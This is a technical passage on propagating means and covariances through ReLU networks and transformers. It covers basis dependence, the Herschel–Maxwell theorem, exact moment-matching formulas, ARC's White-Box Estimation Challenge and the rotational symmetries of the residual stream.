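Equal variances and zero correlations make the estimates agree across bases, but they don't make the coordinates independent. Suppose h₁ and h₂ are independent fair coin flips, each +1 or −1. Their covariance matrix is the identity, so the coordinates stay uncorrelated under any rotation. After a 45-degree rotation, however, one coordinate is proportional to the sum of the flips and the other to their difference. Exactly one of these is zero on every pair of flips, so the new coordinates are dependent. Diagonal propagation gives 0.564 for the mean of ReLU(h₁ + h₂) in every basis. The true mean is 0.5, since the sum is 2 a quarter of the time and otherwise zero or negative.

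Full independence in every orthonormal basis (one whose axes are perpendicular and have unit length) is a much stronger condition. The Herschel–Maxwell theorem leads to the distributions that meet it. Bryc (1995), in *Normal Distribution*, traces the theorem to the astronomer John Herschel, who imagined dropping a ball towards a mark on the ground. He assumed that the probability of a miss depended only on its distance from the mark, and that the errors along two perpendicular directions were independent. These two assumptions fix the form of the distribution. Ten years later, James Clerk Maxwell used the same reasoning for the velocities of gas molecules, without analysing how the molecules collide.

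In modern terms, if rotations leave the joint distribution of X and Y unchanged, and X and Y are independent, then both are normally distributed. The proof is short when X and Y have a continuous, positive density. By symmetry they share the same density f, and independence makes their joint density f(x)f(y). Because rotations don't change this product, it can depend only on x² + y². The points (x, y) and (√(x² + y²), 0) are equally far from the origin, so

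f(x)f(y) = f(√(x² + y²)) f(0).

Divide both sides by f(0)² and take logarithms. If L(u) = ln(f(√u)/f(0)), the equation becomes

L(x²) + L(y²) = L(x² + y²).

The only continuous functions that satisfy L(u + v) = L(u) + L(v) are straight lines through the origin, so L(u) = −au for some constant a. Therefore f(x) = f(0)e^(−ax²), and a must be positive for the total probability to be finite. This is a normal density with mean 0. With more than two coordinates, the same argument applies to each pair.

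As Bryc recounts, Mark Kac proved that if X and Y remain independent after every rotation, they must be Gaussian, even without Herschel's assumption that the distribution looks the same from every direction. His proof used only a 45-degree rotation, and Sergei Bernstein independently found that stronger result. If X and Y have variances v₁ and v₂, their covariance after this rotation is (v₂ − v₁)/2, which must be zero, so the variances are equal. The only distributions with independent coordinates in every orthonormal basis are therefore isotropic Gaussians, which may have any mean.

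A layer of ReLU outputs can't have such a distribution, apart from the trivial case of constant outputs, because an output that is sometimes positive and exactly zero with positive probability is not normal. If two such outputs were independent in the neuron basis, rotating them by 45 degrees would make them dependent, by Bernstein's result. So after the first nonlinearity, the independence assumption can't hold in every basis, and a method that makes it has to rely on a particular one.

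### Two repairs that ignore the choice of axes

We can remove the dependence on rotation by discarding more information. Rotations preserve the trace of Σ, tr(Σ), which is the sum of the variances. We could keep only this total and divide it equally among the coordinates, replacing Σ with (tr(Σ)/n)I, where I is the identity matrix. This is also the maximum-entropy guess given only the means and the total variance. Wu and colleagues' version of mean propagation uses this total as its only extra number besides the means.

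In the two-neuron example, the total variance is 2, so each coordinate gets a variance of 1. The estimate for ReLU(h₁ + h₂) is then 0.564 in every basis. The repair makes the estimates agree, but the shared value is the least accurate one that diagonal propagation gave. The repair also gives 0.564 for ReLU(h₁ − h₂), which is again the least accurate value in the table.

A less drastic repair is to average the retained covariance matrix Rᵀ D(RΣRᵀ)R over all rotations R of the axes. For each rotation, each of the n axes contributes (uᵀΣu)uuᵀ to the matrix, where u is the unit vector along that axis and uᵀΣu is the variance in its direction. Under a uniformly random rotation, each axis points in a uniformly random direction, so the result is n times the average of (uᵀΣu)uuᵀ over all unit vectors u.

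This average depends on only two numbers, the mean α of uᵢ⁴ and the mean β of uᵢ²uⱼ² for i ≠ j. *Mahalanobis++* (2025), a paper on detecting inputs unlike a network's training data, uses the same quantities. Rotating uᵢ and uⱼ by 45 degrees doesn't change their joint distribution, and it turns the product uᵢuⱼ into (uᵢ² − uⱼ²)/2, up to sign. Squaring and averaging gives β = (α − β)/2, so α = 3β. Because u has length 1, the mean of (u₁² + … + uₙ²)² is 1, which gives nα + n(n − 1)β = 1. Therefore β = 1/(n(n + 2)) and α = 3/(n(n + 2)).

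Now choose axes along which Σ is diagonal, with variances λ₁, …, λₙ. The averaged matrix is diagonal along the same axes, and its i-th entry is

n(αλᵢ + β × the sum of the other variances) = (2λᵢ + tr(Σ))/(n + 2).

In any basis, the averaged matrix is therefore

(2Σ + tr(Σ)I)/(n + 2).

For the two neurons, this keeps both variances at 1 and halves the covariance to 0.4. The variance of h₁ + h₂ becomes 2.8, so the estimate for ReLU(h₁ + h₂) is 0.668, about midway between 0.564 and 0.757. For ReLU(h₁ − h₂) the estimate is 0.437, still far above the true 0.252. Averaging the final estimates over all rotations, instead of averaging the matrices, gives 0.664 for the sum, which is almost the same.

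The improvement shrinks as the layer grows, because averaging multiplies every covariance by 2/(n + 2). Suppose h₁ and h₂ belong to a layer of n neurons that all have variance 1, and the next neuron takes only those two as input. The estimate for ReLU(h₁ + h₂) is 0.601 when n = 10 and 0.566 when n = 256, while the true mean is 0.757 in both cases. In a wide layer, most random axes are nearly perpendicular to the direction in which the two neurons vary together, so few of them capture much of the correlation.

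Averaging over bases retains a little more of the effect of correlation when the whole layer shares it. If all 256 neurons have variance 1 and pairwise correlation 0.8, and the next neuron adds them up, the true mean of its output is 91.4. Keeping only the total variance gives an estimate of 6.4, and averaging gives 10.3. Diagonal propagation would be exact in a basis with one axis along the direction of the sum, which is a reason to choose the basis deliberately instead of averaging over bases.

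Averaging also doesn't remove the need to know Σ, since the formula for the averaged matrix requires it. Anyone who has Σ can calculate the correct variance of the weighted sum directly. The averaged matrix contains the same information as Σ, because we can solve the formula for Σ. The estimate is poor only because the method uses the averaged matrix as though it were Σ.

Unlike diagonal propagation, both repairs give estimates that can change when a neuron is rescaled and its outgoing weight is adjusted to compensate. Suppose we double h₁ and halve the weight that reads it. Diagonal propagation multiplies the variance by 4 and the squared weight by 1/4, so its estimate stays at 0.564. Using only the total variance splits 4 + 1 = 5 equally between the two coordinates, and the estimate rises from 0.564 to 0.705. The averaged estimate rises from 0.668 to 0.732. This is a substantial loss because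 positive rescalings of individual neurons are among the few changes of basis that commute with ReLU. The higher estimates are closer to the true mean in this example, but doubling h₂ and halving its weight would have raised them just as much, and for ReLU(h₁ − h₂) raising the estimate makes it less accurate.

Keeping the full covariance matrix Σ avoids these problems at the linear step. For weights w, the variance wᵀΣw remains 3.6 after any rotation or rescaling, as long as the weights change to compensate. ReLU changes the covariances as well as the variances, so the method also needs a rule for carrying the off-diagonal entries through the nonlinearity. *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* (Wright, Nakahira and Moura, 2024) provides such a rule.

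## Tracking the full covariance matrix

Covariance propagation keeps every entry of the covariance matrix Σ, so its estimate stays the same when we rotate, stretch or shear a layer's axes and adjust the next layer's weights to compensate. A nonlinear change of coordinates can still alter the estimate. The estimate can also be wrong, because the method treats every layer as Gaussian.

### Why linear changes cancel

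As shown earlier, if we replace h by Ah, where A is any invertible matrix, the compensated weights WA⁻¹ leave the mean of the next layer's weighted sums at Wμ. They cancel A in the covariance matrix too. The covariance matrix of Ah is AΣAᵀ, so that of the weighted sums is

(WA⁻¹)(AΣAᵀ)(WA⁻¹)ᵀ = WΣWᵀ,

which doesn't depend on A.

The method also replaces the true distribution with the Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance. We could fit this Gaussian to h and then apply A, or apply A first and fit a Gaussian to Ah. Both orders give the Gaussian with mean Aμ and covariance AΣAᵀ, because a linear map of a Gaussian is Gaussian and a Gaussian is determined by its mean and covariance. Diagonal propagation depends on the basis because dropping the off-diagonal entries before applying A can give a different result from dropping them afterward. With the full covariance, the input to the nonlinearity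 has the same Gaussian approximation in every linear basis, so the means and covariances computed for its output are also the same. This holds at every layer, so the final estimate doesn't depend on the linear basis.

In a plain stack of layers, fitting the Gaussian before or after a weight matrix also gives the same approximation, because only a linear map separates the two. Wright and colleagues treat the weighted sums as Gaussian, while Kuang and Lin (2026), in *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks*, fit a Gaussian to each layer's output.

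### Storing less than the whole matrix

A layer of 4,096 neurons has about 8.4 million distinct variances and covariances, and Wright and colleagues acknowledge that methods of this kind are hard to scale. Compressing Σ is the obvious remedy, but it can make the estimate depend on the basis again.

One such format is D + UUᵀ, where D is diagonal and U has only a few columns. Each column of U represents a hidden factor that several neurons share, and D holds the variance that each neuron has on its own. Suppose four neurons of variance 1 form two pairs, with correlation 0.8 within each pair and none between the pairs. One factor can't describe this, because it would have to affect all four neurons to produce the covariance within both pairs, and it would then also correlate neurons from different pairs. If the method keeps the covariance of one pair and drops that of the other, it gives the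 sum of all four neurons a variance of 5.6 instead of 7.2, and estimates the mean of its ReLU as 0.944 instead of 1.070. After a 45-degree rotation within each pair, Σ is diagonal, so D alone stores it exactly.

Rotation can break the format D + UUᵀ because rotating the diagonal part, D, generally produces off-diagonal entries. If we replace D with a multiple of the identity, any rotation preserves the format, because RRᵀ = I. But rescaling a single neuron, which preserves the format D + UUᵀ, does not preserve this new one.

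### Passing a covariance through the nonlinearity

Let zᵢ and zⱼ be two weighted sums with covariance c. Let Mᵢ be the mean of φ(zᵢ), considered as a function of the mean of zᵢ, and write Mᵢ′, Mᵢ″ and so on for its derivatives. If zᵢ and zⱼ are jointly Gaussian, the formula of Wright and colleagues is

Cov(φ(zᵢ), φ(zⱼ)) = c Mᵢ′Mⱼ′ + (c²/2) Mᵢ″Mⱼ″ + (c³/6) Mᵢ‴Mⱼ‴ + …

where the k-th term has the factor cᵏ/k!. (They write it with correlations and standard deviations, which comes to the same thing.) In the Fourier transform of a two-variable Gaussian, the correlation appears in only one exponential factor. Expanding that factor as a power series gives one term of the formula for each power of c.

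The derivative Mᵢ′ is the average slope of φ over the distribution of zᵢ. The first term therefore treats each neuron as a linear function with that slope. For ReLU, the slope is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off, so Mᵢ′ is the probability that the neuron is on.

The second term corrects for curvature. All of ReLU's curvature is at its corner, so Mᵢ″ is the probability density of zᵢ at zero. The term is never negative, because c² and both densities are at least zero, so it strengthens a positive covariance and weakens a negative one. The weakening is expected, because ReLU cuts off the low values that each of two negatively correlated neurons tends to take when the other is high.

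If zᵢ and zⱼ have mean 0 and variance 1, each neuron is on half the time and each density at zero is 0.399. The terms then add up as follows.

| Terms kept | Correlation 0.8 | Correlation −0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2000 | −0.2000 |
| 2 | 0.2509 | −0.1491 |
| 4 | 0.2536 | −0.1464 |
| All | 0.2544 | −0.1456 |

Truncating the series makes the estimate less accurate but doesn't make it depend on the basis, because every term uses only the means and covariances of the weighted sums, which are the same in every linear basis. Truncation also can't produce a negative variance if we keep one term for the covariances and calculate the variances exactly. The first term multiplies each row and column of the old covariance matrix by the corresponding neuron's average slope, which leaves a valid covariance matrix. Every term in the series for a variance is a square, so the exact variances are at least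 as large as the diagonal entries of that matrix. Replacing the diagonal with them therefore only adds non-negative amounts, which keeps the matrix valid. Tracking only selected pairs did give negative variances in earlier examples.

Kuang and Lin replaced the series with closed formulas for several nonlinearities, including ReLU, sine and GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU). They also covered residual layers, which add a linear function of the input to the nonlinear output. The output covariance of these layers depends on the covariance between φ(z) and the inputs. For Gaussian variables, this is the covariance between z and the input times the average slope of φ. If x is a standard Gaussian, ReLU(x) has variance 0.341 and covariance 0.5 with x, so x + ReLU(x) has variance 1 + 0.341 + 2 × 0.5 = 2.341. Treating x and ReLU(x) as independent would give 1.341.

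### Matching moments with the wrong shape

When the input is Gaussian, exact formulas give the correct mean and covariance after one hidden layer. Errors begin when the method treats that layer's output as Gaussian too. For example, suppose again that zᵢ and zⱼ have correlation 0.8, and that the next neuron computes ReLU(a − b), where a = ReLU(zᵢ) and b = ReLU(zⱼ). The true mean of this neuron's output is 0.126. Covariance propagation computes the correct variance for a − b, 0.173, and estimates the mean output as 0.166. Diagonal propagation computes a variance of 0.682 for a − b and estimates the mean output as 0.329.

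Keeping the covariance removes most of the error, but the estimate is still nearly a third too high. About 40% of the time both neurons are off, so a − b is exactly zero, but a Gaussian with positive variance assigns zero probability to any single value. Rotating a and b before the next layer would give the same estimate, 0.166.

The simplest case of this problem has one variable. A variable that equals +1 or −1 with equal probability has mean 0 and variance 1, as a standard Gaussian does. Its mean after a ReLU is 0.5, while the Gaussian's is 0.399. A method that keeps only means and covariances gives the same estimate for both, in any linear basis.

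Kuang and Lin constructed a network in which this error can be arbitrarily large. A hidden neuron outputs 2 when its standard Gaussian input is positive and 0 otherwise, so its output has mean 1 and variance 1. The next neuron outputs a constant α if this output exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The output never exceeds 3, so the true mean is 0. But a Gaussian with the same mean and variance exceeds 3 with probability 0.023, so the estimate, and therefore the error, is 0.023α.

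There are two reasons to think that ordinary networks usually behave better than this. The first is the central limit theorem. In a wide layer, each weighted sum adds up many activations, and if no small group dominates and the dependence among them is weak enough, the sum is close to Gaussian even though the activations are not. The second is a result for inputs that vary little. Kuang and Lin prove that halving the input's standard deviation shrinks their bound on the error by a factor of 16, while the error of linearization, which replaces each nonlinearity with its tangent line at the mean, typically shrinks only by a factor of 4. Their proof measures error by the averages of smooth functions of the output and requires a smooth nonlinearity, which excludes ReLU.

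### Logarithms and other nonlinear coordinates

Let a = exp(g), where g is a standard Gaussian. Then a has mean √e = 1.649 and variance e² − e = 4.671. A Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ² has third moment μ³ + 3μσ², so fitting one to a gives

1.649³ + 3 × 1.649 × 4.671 = 27.6.

The true third moment is the mean of exp(3g), which is exp(9/2) = 90.0. If we take the logarithm of a before fitting the Gaussian, we recover g, and the estimate is exact. Both fits start from the same information, because the logarithm is invertible. The Gaussian fitted directly to a also assigns 22% probability to negative values, although a is always positive.

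Taking logarithms can make the estimate worse. Suppose a is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so its true third moment is 0.25. A Gaussian fitted directly to a has mean 1/2 and variance 1/12, which gives exactly 0.25. The logarithm of a has mean −1 and variance 1, and a Gaussian fitted to it gives a third moment of exp(−3 + 9/2) = 4.48, even though a never exceeds 1.

We can't remove the dependence on nonlinear changes of coordinates as we did for linear ones. For any single variable with a continuous distribution, some increasing map makes the distribution exactly Gaussian, so a Gaussian fit in that coordinate is exact. If the estimates agreed in every nonlinear coordinate, they would therefore all have to be exact, and a mean and a variance don't contain enough information for that.

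The same kind of choice arises whenever a network produces probabilities. A classifier first calculates unbounded scores called logits, then uses a function called softmax to turn them into probabilities that add up to 1. The distributions of the logits and the probabilities can have very different shapes. Suppose a network converts a score x into the probability Φ(x), where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function, and x is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 8. About two thirds of the resulting probabilities are below 0.1 or above 0.9. A Gaussian fitted to the scores is exact, but one fitted to the probabilities has mean 0.5 and variance 0.174, and 23% of it lies outside the range from 0 to 1.

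Wright and colleagues suggest calculating the moments of the logits if softmax is the last step. This doesn't help with attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in a text, because attention applies softmax in the middle of the network. Kuang and Lin's formulas don't cover softmax, and they say the problem appears to be open.

With language models, we can also choose whether to work with probabilities or their logarithms. The probability of a long text is the product of one probability per token (a word or part of a word), so its logarithm is a sum. If the terms depend only weakly on one another, a Gaussian is likely to fit the sum better than the product.

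### What the experiments compare

The benefit of keeping covariances depends on how the next layer combines correlated neurons. Kuang and Lin give an extreme example, in which m hidden neurons all copy one standard Gaussian input and the output is their average. The output equals the input, so its variance is 1. Covariance propagation is exact in this example, but treating the neurons as independent gives a variance of 1/m. With 100 neurons, a ReLU applied to the output has a true mean of 0.399, while the estimate assuming independence is 0.040.

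They saw the same underestimate of the spread in many less artificial networks. They took one network from each of 36 families of random networks, which differed in architecture, weights and nonlinearity, and tested it on three input distributions, making 108 cases. As the reference, they ran each network on a large set of evenly spread inputs. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each method's output distribution and the Gaussian with the true mean and covariance, so the scores reflect only errors in those moments.

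For inputs with large variance, linearization's divergence was typically about 340 times that of exact moment matching, excluding a few cases in which linearization gave no finite result. Linearization has these large errors even though it also tracks the full covariance matrix through the network and gives the same answer in every linear basis.

Two versions of the unscented transform, which runs a few representative points through the nonlinearity, had divergences about 33 and 2,000 times as large. These points usually come from a square root of the covariance matrix, which has many square roots. A rule for picking one, such as requiring it to be triangular, can make the method depend on the axes.

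Anqi Wu and others used full covariance matrices earlier, in deterministic variational inference (2019). This method trains Bayesian neural networks, whose weights are random variables, without sampling the weights. For a layer of n neurons, it takes on the order of n³ operations, while drawing s samples takes on the order of sn². Wu and her co-authors had only approximate formulas for the covariance of two ReLU outputs. Wright and colleagues checked these formulas for inputs with variance 1, correlation 0.5 and means between −5 and 5. The covariances in this range are at most 0.5, and the formulas' largest error was 0.116. The largest error was 0.020 with one term of the new series and 0.0004 with four.

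Wright and colleagues then tested whole networks with random weights. For each of 200 random input distributions, they ran a network on 75,000 samples and divided the output's sampled variance by the propagated variance. They did the same for PL-DNN, an older method that replaces the network with a piecewise-linear approximation. A perfect method would give a ratio of 1. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the ratios.

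| Network | Wright and colleagues | PL-DNN |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 4 layers | 1.010 ± 0.011 | 1.155 ± 0.311 |
| Fully connected, 8 layers | 1.016 ± 0.017 | 1.067 ± 0.419 |
| Convolutional, 4 layers | 1.007 ± 0.006 | 1.222 ± 0.240 |
| Convolutional, 8 layers | 1.009 ± 0.007 | 1.184 ± 0.347 |

The propagated variances were thus about 1% too low on average. For a trained network that classifies handwritten digits, the average ratios for the ten outputs were between 1.001 and 1.009, while those of PL-DNN were between 1.38 and 1.73. This is encouraging, since training can create correlations that random weights lack. However, each input distribution in that test was a single image plus Gaussian noise. An average over all the images would be harder to estimate, because real images do not follow a Gaussian distribution. PL-DNN also differs from diagonal propagation, so these tests don't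 show how much of the accuracy comes from the off-diagonal entries.

Wright and colleagues used their formula to train small Bayesian networks on nine datasets. The results were close to those of deterministic variational inference, and slightly worse on one dataset. As with Gast and Roth's networks, training can compensate for a faulty propagation rule, so Kuang and Lin trained their Bayesian networks by sampling before comparing the rules. On the two of eleven datasets that they highlight, the series became more accurate with each added term, and the exact formulas were the most accurate.

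Wu and colleagues conjecture that in a wide random network with L hidden layers of n neurons, the squared error, relative to the output's variance, is at most a constant times L/n for their version of mean propagation and a constant times (L/n)² for covariance propagation. Covariance propagation takes about n times as much computation. If they are right, the extra computation is worthwhile in a wide, shallow network but not when the depth approaches the width.

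### A contest at equal cost

In May 2026, ARC opened the White-Box Estimation Challenge, which it runs with AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning competitions. The contest tests estimators under a fixed limit on computation. Each entry receives the weights of a random ReLU network and must return the mean activation of every neuron for standard Gaussian inputs. Entries may use the weights, run the network on samples, or both. AIcrowd's *Problem Setup* defines the score as the mean squared error in the last layer times the fraction of the allowed computation used. Fractions below 0.1 count as 0.1. Lower scores are better.

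The networks in the first prize round had 32 layers of 256 neurons, and the budget was 2.72 × 10¹¹ operations, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). Running such a network once takes about 4.2 million operations (2 × 256² × 32), so the budget covers roughly 65,000 runs.

ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling, but AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the most successful methods in the first round tended to be variations on it. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, by the entrant skye_nygaard (2026), describes running each network on a fixed, carefully spaced set of inputs instead of random ones, and reports a score 4.2 times lower than a Monte Carlo reference's.

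For the second round, the organizers changed the networks to 16 layers of 1,024 neurons to make methods like covariance propagation more competitive. This lowered the ratio L/n from 1/8 to 1/64, so the conjectured bound for full covariance fell by a factor of 64. The budget still covers about 65,000 runs, so sampling gained no comparable advantage. When AIcrowd announced the change, neither round had an official final ranking. AIcrowd was still re-running first-round entries on private networks, and the second round closes on 17 October 2026.

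The contest supplies example estimators, including one for mean propagation. A participant's report, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), describes another that propagates the full covariance matrix but keeps only the first term of the series for covariances. In the participant's tests on 100 public networks from the second round, it had a mean squared error of 4.05 × 10⁻⁶ and used 2.4% of the budget. An improved form of sampling with 4,038 runs had an error 2.65 times as large. A mixture of 75% covariance propagation and 25% sampling had about a quarter less error than covariance propagation alone, because the two methods' errors were almost uncorrelated.

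A language model did most of the work behind this report, and the main figures come from the participant's own tests, so they are unofficial and still need checking. If they are right and sampling error is inversely proportional to the number of runs, sampling would match covariance propagation after about 10,700 runs, a sixth of the budget. With the whole budget, sampling's error would be about a sixth of covariance propagation's. Covariance propagation can't use the remaining budget in the same way, because repeating it gives the same answer. When the participant added the second term of the series, the error rose by 1.2% on the one network tested. One network is too few to judge the term, but the result is consistent with the method's main error coming from treating the layers as Gaussian.

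## Hidden neurons and the residual stream

A full covariance matrix takes a lot of computation for layers as wide as those of a language model. An estimator can save computation by dropping covariances, but its estimate then depends on the basis in which it drops them. Most language models are transformers, whose architecture fixes the basis for the hidden neurons but leaves it almost free in the residual stream.

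A transformer gives each token a vector and passes it through a series of blocks. Attention blocks combine information from different tokens, while feed-forward blocks process each token separately. Each block computes an output from the vector and adds it to the vector, and this running sum is the residual stream. A feed-forward block, which has one hidden layer, multiplies the vector by a weight matrix, applies an elementwise nonlinearity and multiplies the result by a second matrix. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) studied models whose residual stream has 768 coordinates and whose hidden layers have 3,072 neurons each.

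A basis is privileged if the architecture or the training distinguishes it from its rotations. The nonlinearity privileges the basis of hidden neurons. The architecture privileges almost no basis in the residual stream, yet trained models often have very large values on a few of the stream's axes.

### Changes of basis that commute with ReLU

In an earlier example, a quarter turn followed by ReLU gave a different result from ReLU followed by a quarter turn. Almost every change of basis behaves this way. If we apply an invertible matrix A just before ReLU and want to undo it later, we need a matrix B with ReLU(Az) = B ReLU(z) for every vector z. Let aⱼ and bⱼ be the j-th columns of A and B, and let eⱼ be the vector with 1 in position j and 0 elsewhere.

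- Setting z = −eⱼ gives ReLU(−aⱼ) = 0, so A has no negative entries.
- Setting z = eⱼ then gives aⱼ = bⱼ, so B is the same matrix as A.
- Setting z = eⱼ − eₖ gives ReLU(aⱼ − aₖ) = aⱼ. In any row where aⱼ is positive, aₖ must therefore be zero.

Each row of A has at most one non-zero entry, and since A is invertible, it has exactly one in every row and every column. So A can only relabel the neurons and multiply them by positive factors. If A is a rotation, it also preserves lengths, so these factors are all 1 and A only relabels the neurons. The later weights therefore can't compensate for any other rotation before the nonlinearity.

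Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) conclude in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that single neurons are more likely to have a meaning of their own than single coordinates of a purely linear layer, because the nonlinearity breaks the symmetry.

The symmetry depends on the choice of nonlinearity. Bird (2026), in *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies*, proposes functions f that satisfy f(Rz) = R f(z) for every rotation R. This condition nearly determines f. Any rotation or reflection that leaves z in place must also leave f(z) in place, so f(z) has to lie along z. Some rotation takes z to any other vector of the same length, so the size of f(z) can depend only on the length of z. The general form is

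f(z) = σ(‖z‖) z/‖z‖,

where ‖z‖ is the length of z and σ is an ordinary function of one number, such as tanh.

Rotations can then pass through the nonlinearity, and Bird uses this to simplify a layer. Leaving out biases, take the network W₃ f(W₂ f(W₁x)). The singular value decomposition writes W₂ as RΛQᵀ, where R and Q are rotations and Λ is diagonal. The network is therefore equal to

(W₃R) f(Λ f(QᵀW₁x)).

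The outer matrices have absorbed both rotations, and each coordinate of the middle layer now connects to only one coordinate of the next. The diagonal matrix Λ can't introduce a correlation between uncorrelated coordinates. But each output of f still depends on all the coordinates, through the length of the whole vector.

### One neuron at a time

An elementwise nonlinearity makes each neuron's mean output easier to estimate. The output of neuron i is φ(zᵢ), where zᵢ is its pre-activation, the weighted sum that enters the nonlinearity. The mean of φ(zᵢ) depends only on the distribution of zᵢ, so correlations between pre-activations don't affect it.

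Isotropic functions lack this property. Suppose a layer has two inputs, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The table shows the mean of the first output for three ways the inputs can vary together.

| Inputs | Elementwise tanh | Isotropic tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Always equal | 0.381 | 0.314 |
| Independent | 0.381 | 0.347 |
| Never equal | 0.381 | 0.381 |

If the vector h that enters a layer is Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ, the mean output of a neuron with weights w depends only on the mean of its weighted sum and the variance wᵀΣw. An estimator therefore needs the correct variance only along the directions given by the rows of the weight matrix. A hidden layer in Oskin's models has 3,072 such directions, while the covariance matrix of its 768 inputs has 295,296 distinct entries. An error in Σ does not affect the neurons' mean outputs if it leaves the variance along all 3,072 directions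 unchanged.

Rotating the axes of h leaves these weighted sums unchanged, because the compensated weights rotate too. The rotation only changes how well a diagonal estimator measures their variances.

For a network with one hidden layer and a linear output, the means of the neurons are enough to compute the mean output, because the mean of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the means. In a deeper network, a neuron in the next hidden layer adds up many outputs φ(zᵢ), and the variance of that sum includes their covariances, which depend on how the pre-activations vary together. The simplification therefore covers only the means of one layer, and an estimator that continues to the next layer has to compute the covariances or make assumptions about them.

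### Rotating after the nonlinearity

Although a rotation can't pass through ReLU, it can act on ReLU's outputs, because the next weight matrix can undo it. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami et al., 2024) does this in working language models. It rotates the hidden activations of each feed-forward block in an extra step after the nonlinearity and builds the inverse rotation into the next matrix. An estimator doesn't need the extra step, because it can rotate its description of the activations and leave the network unchanged.

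It is easy to confuse the basis in which we apply ReLU with the basis in which we assume independence. We have to apply ReLU in the neuron basis because the network does, but we can assume independence in a different one. A basis can be privileged for the function the network computes even if its coordinates aren't independent.

In the previous section's example, the pre-activations of the two ReLU outputs a and b had correlation 0.8. Diagonal propagation in the neuron basis estimated the mean of ReLU(a − b) as 0.329, while the true mean was 0.126. After a 45-degree rotation of the outputs, the new coordinates (a + b)/√2 and (b − a)/√2 are uncorrelated, with variances of 0.595 and 0.086. Diagonal propagation then gives a − b its correct variance, 0.173, and the estimate falls to 0.166. This is much closer to the true mean, even though the ReLU that produced a and b does not act along the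 rotated axes.

If the two pre-activations had been independent, a and b would have been independent too, and the neuron basis would have been the right one. Whether the neuron basis is right depends on the weights and the inputs, so the form of the nonlinearity alone doesn't determine it.

### A rotation shared by every block

The weights can fully compensate for a rotation of the residual stream, leaving normalization aside for now. Suppose we multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by a rotation matrix R, and replace every matrix W that reads from it with WRᵀ. The stream x then becomes Rx, and each block receives WRᵀRx = Wx, as before. The matrices that write include the table of token vectors at the start, and those that read include the matrix that produces the final scores.

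All the blocks must use the same rotation because the stream is a sum. If two blocks write u and v, then Ru + Rv = R(u + v), so applying the inverse of R recovers u + v. If the blocks used different rotations, no single matrix could undo both.

Transformers also normalize the stream before each block reads it, and this restricts the possible changes of basis. RMSNorm, the usual method in recent models, divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates. For a stream of d coordinates,

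RMSNorm(x) = √d x/‖x‖.

A rotation doesn't change the length ‖x‖, so RMSNorm(Rx) = R RMSNorm(x). For example, (3, 4) has length 5, and RMSNorm maps it to (0.85, 1.13). If we first rotate (3, 4) to (5, 0), RMSNorm gives (1.41, 0), and rotating back gives (0.85, 1.13) again.

Stretching an axis changes a vector's length. If we double the first coordinate of (3, 4), RMSNorm turns (6, 4) into (1.18, 0.78), and halving the first coordinate afterward gives (0.59, 0.78). This vector has the right direction but the wrong length, and the size of the error depends on x, so no fixed weight matrix can correct it. With normalization, the allowed changes of basis shrink from all invertible linear maps to rotations, apart from a single overall scale.

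Most versions of RMSNorm then multiply each coordinate by its own learned gain, and these gains generally don't commute with rotation. Han (2026) notes in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* that only a smaller group of rotations preserves them. Two methods avoid this problem. In *Privacy from Symmetry*, Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues (2026) replaced the gains with a single number, which commutes with every rotation. Ashkboos and colleagues kept the gains but multiplied them into the weight matrices that read the normalized stream. The normalization step is then plain RMSNorm, and the network computes the same function. The second method is enough for estimating the average output of a finished model.

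LayerNorm, an older method, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. Ferrando and colleagues describe this geometrically as removing the part of the vector that lies along (1, 1, …, 1). The subtraction therefore commutes only with rotations that keep this direction on the same line. In *GLF-Q*, Sun, Liang and colleagues (2026) remove this restriction by building the mean subtraction into every matrix that writes to the stream. The stream then always has mean zero, and LayerNorm reduces to RMSNorm with gains and biases, which the next weight matrix can absorb. The network still computes the same function because LayerNorm already removed the mean wherever the stream was read.

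Attention also has a smaller symmetry within each head. A head computes a weighted average of the value vectors of different tokens, then multiplies it by an output matrix. Averaging commutes with any linear map, so we can rotate the value vectors inside each head and undo the rotation in the output matrix without changing the head's output.

| Place in the transformer | Rotations that the weights can absorb |
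|---|---|
| Residual stream with plain RMSNorm | Any rotation, if every block shares it |
| Value vectors of one attention head | Any rotation within the head |
| Hidden neurons, before the nonlinearity | Relabellings only |

Yukhimchuk and colleagues used these symmetries to hide text from a server that runs a model for a client. The client rotates the token vectors with a secret matrix and gives the server matching weights. In tests on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, this cut the share of tokens that an attacker could recover within ten guesses from over 35% to at most 1.3%. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, rose by 0.4% after fine-tuning. The rotated model computes the same function as the original, so the rise must come from the changed normalization or the fine-tuning. The server can still compute the lengths of the vectors and the distances between them, because rotations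 preserve both.

### What this means for a diagonal estimate

Suppose two copies of a language model differ only by a rotation of the residual stream. They give every text the same probability, but a diagonal estimator may give different estimates of the same average for the two copies. The nonlinearity gives us some reason to start from the neuron basis in the hidden layer, but the architecture provides no reason to prefer either copy's basis in the residual stream.

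Han measured a similar effect for a quantity other than an average output. He rotated the activations at layer 12 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model whose residual stream has 896 coordinates, and compared them with the originals. The sum of squared differences between coordinates grew to about 700,000 at a full random rotation. A comparison based on the dot products between activations for different inputs stayed at zero, to machine precision, for every rotation.

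To see how much a diagonal estimate would lose in a typical basis, we can average it over all rotations. An earlier section found that this average gives a unit direction w the variance (2wᵀΣw + tr(Σ))/(n + 2). In a wide stream the first term is usually relatively small, so a diagonal estimate in a random basis gives nearly every direction about the average variance, tr(Σ)/n.

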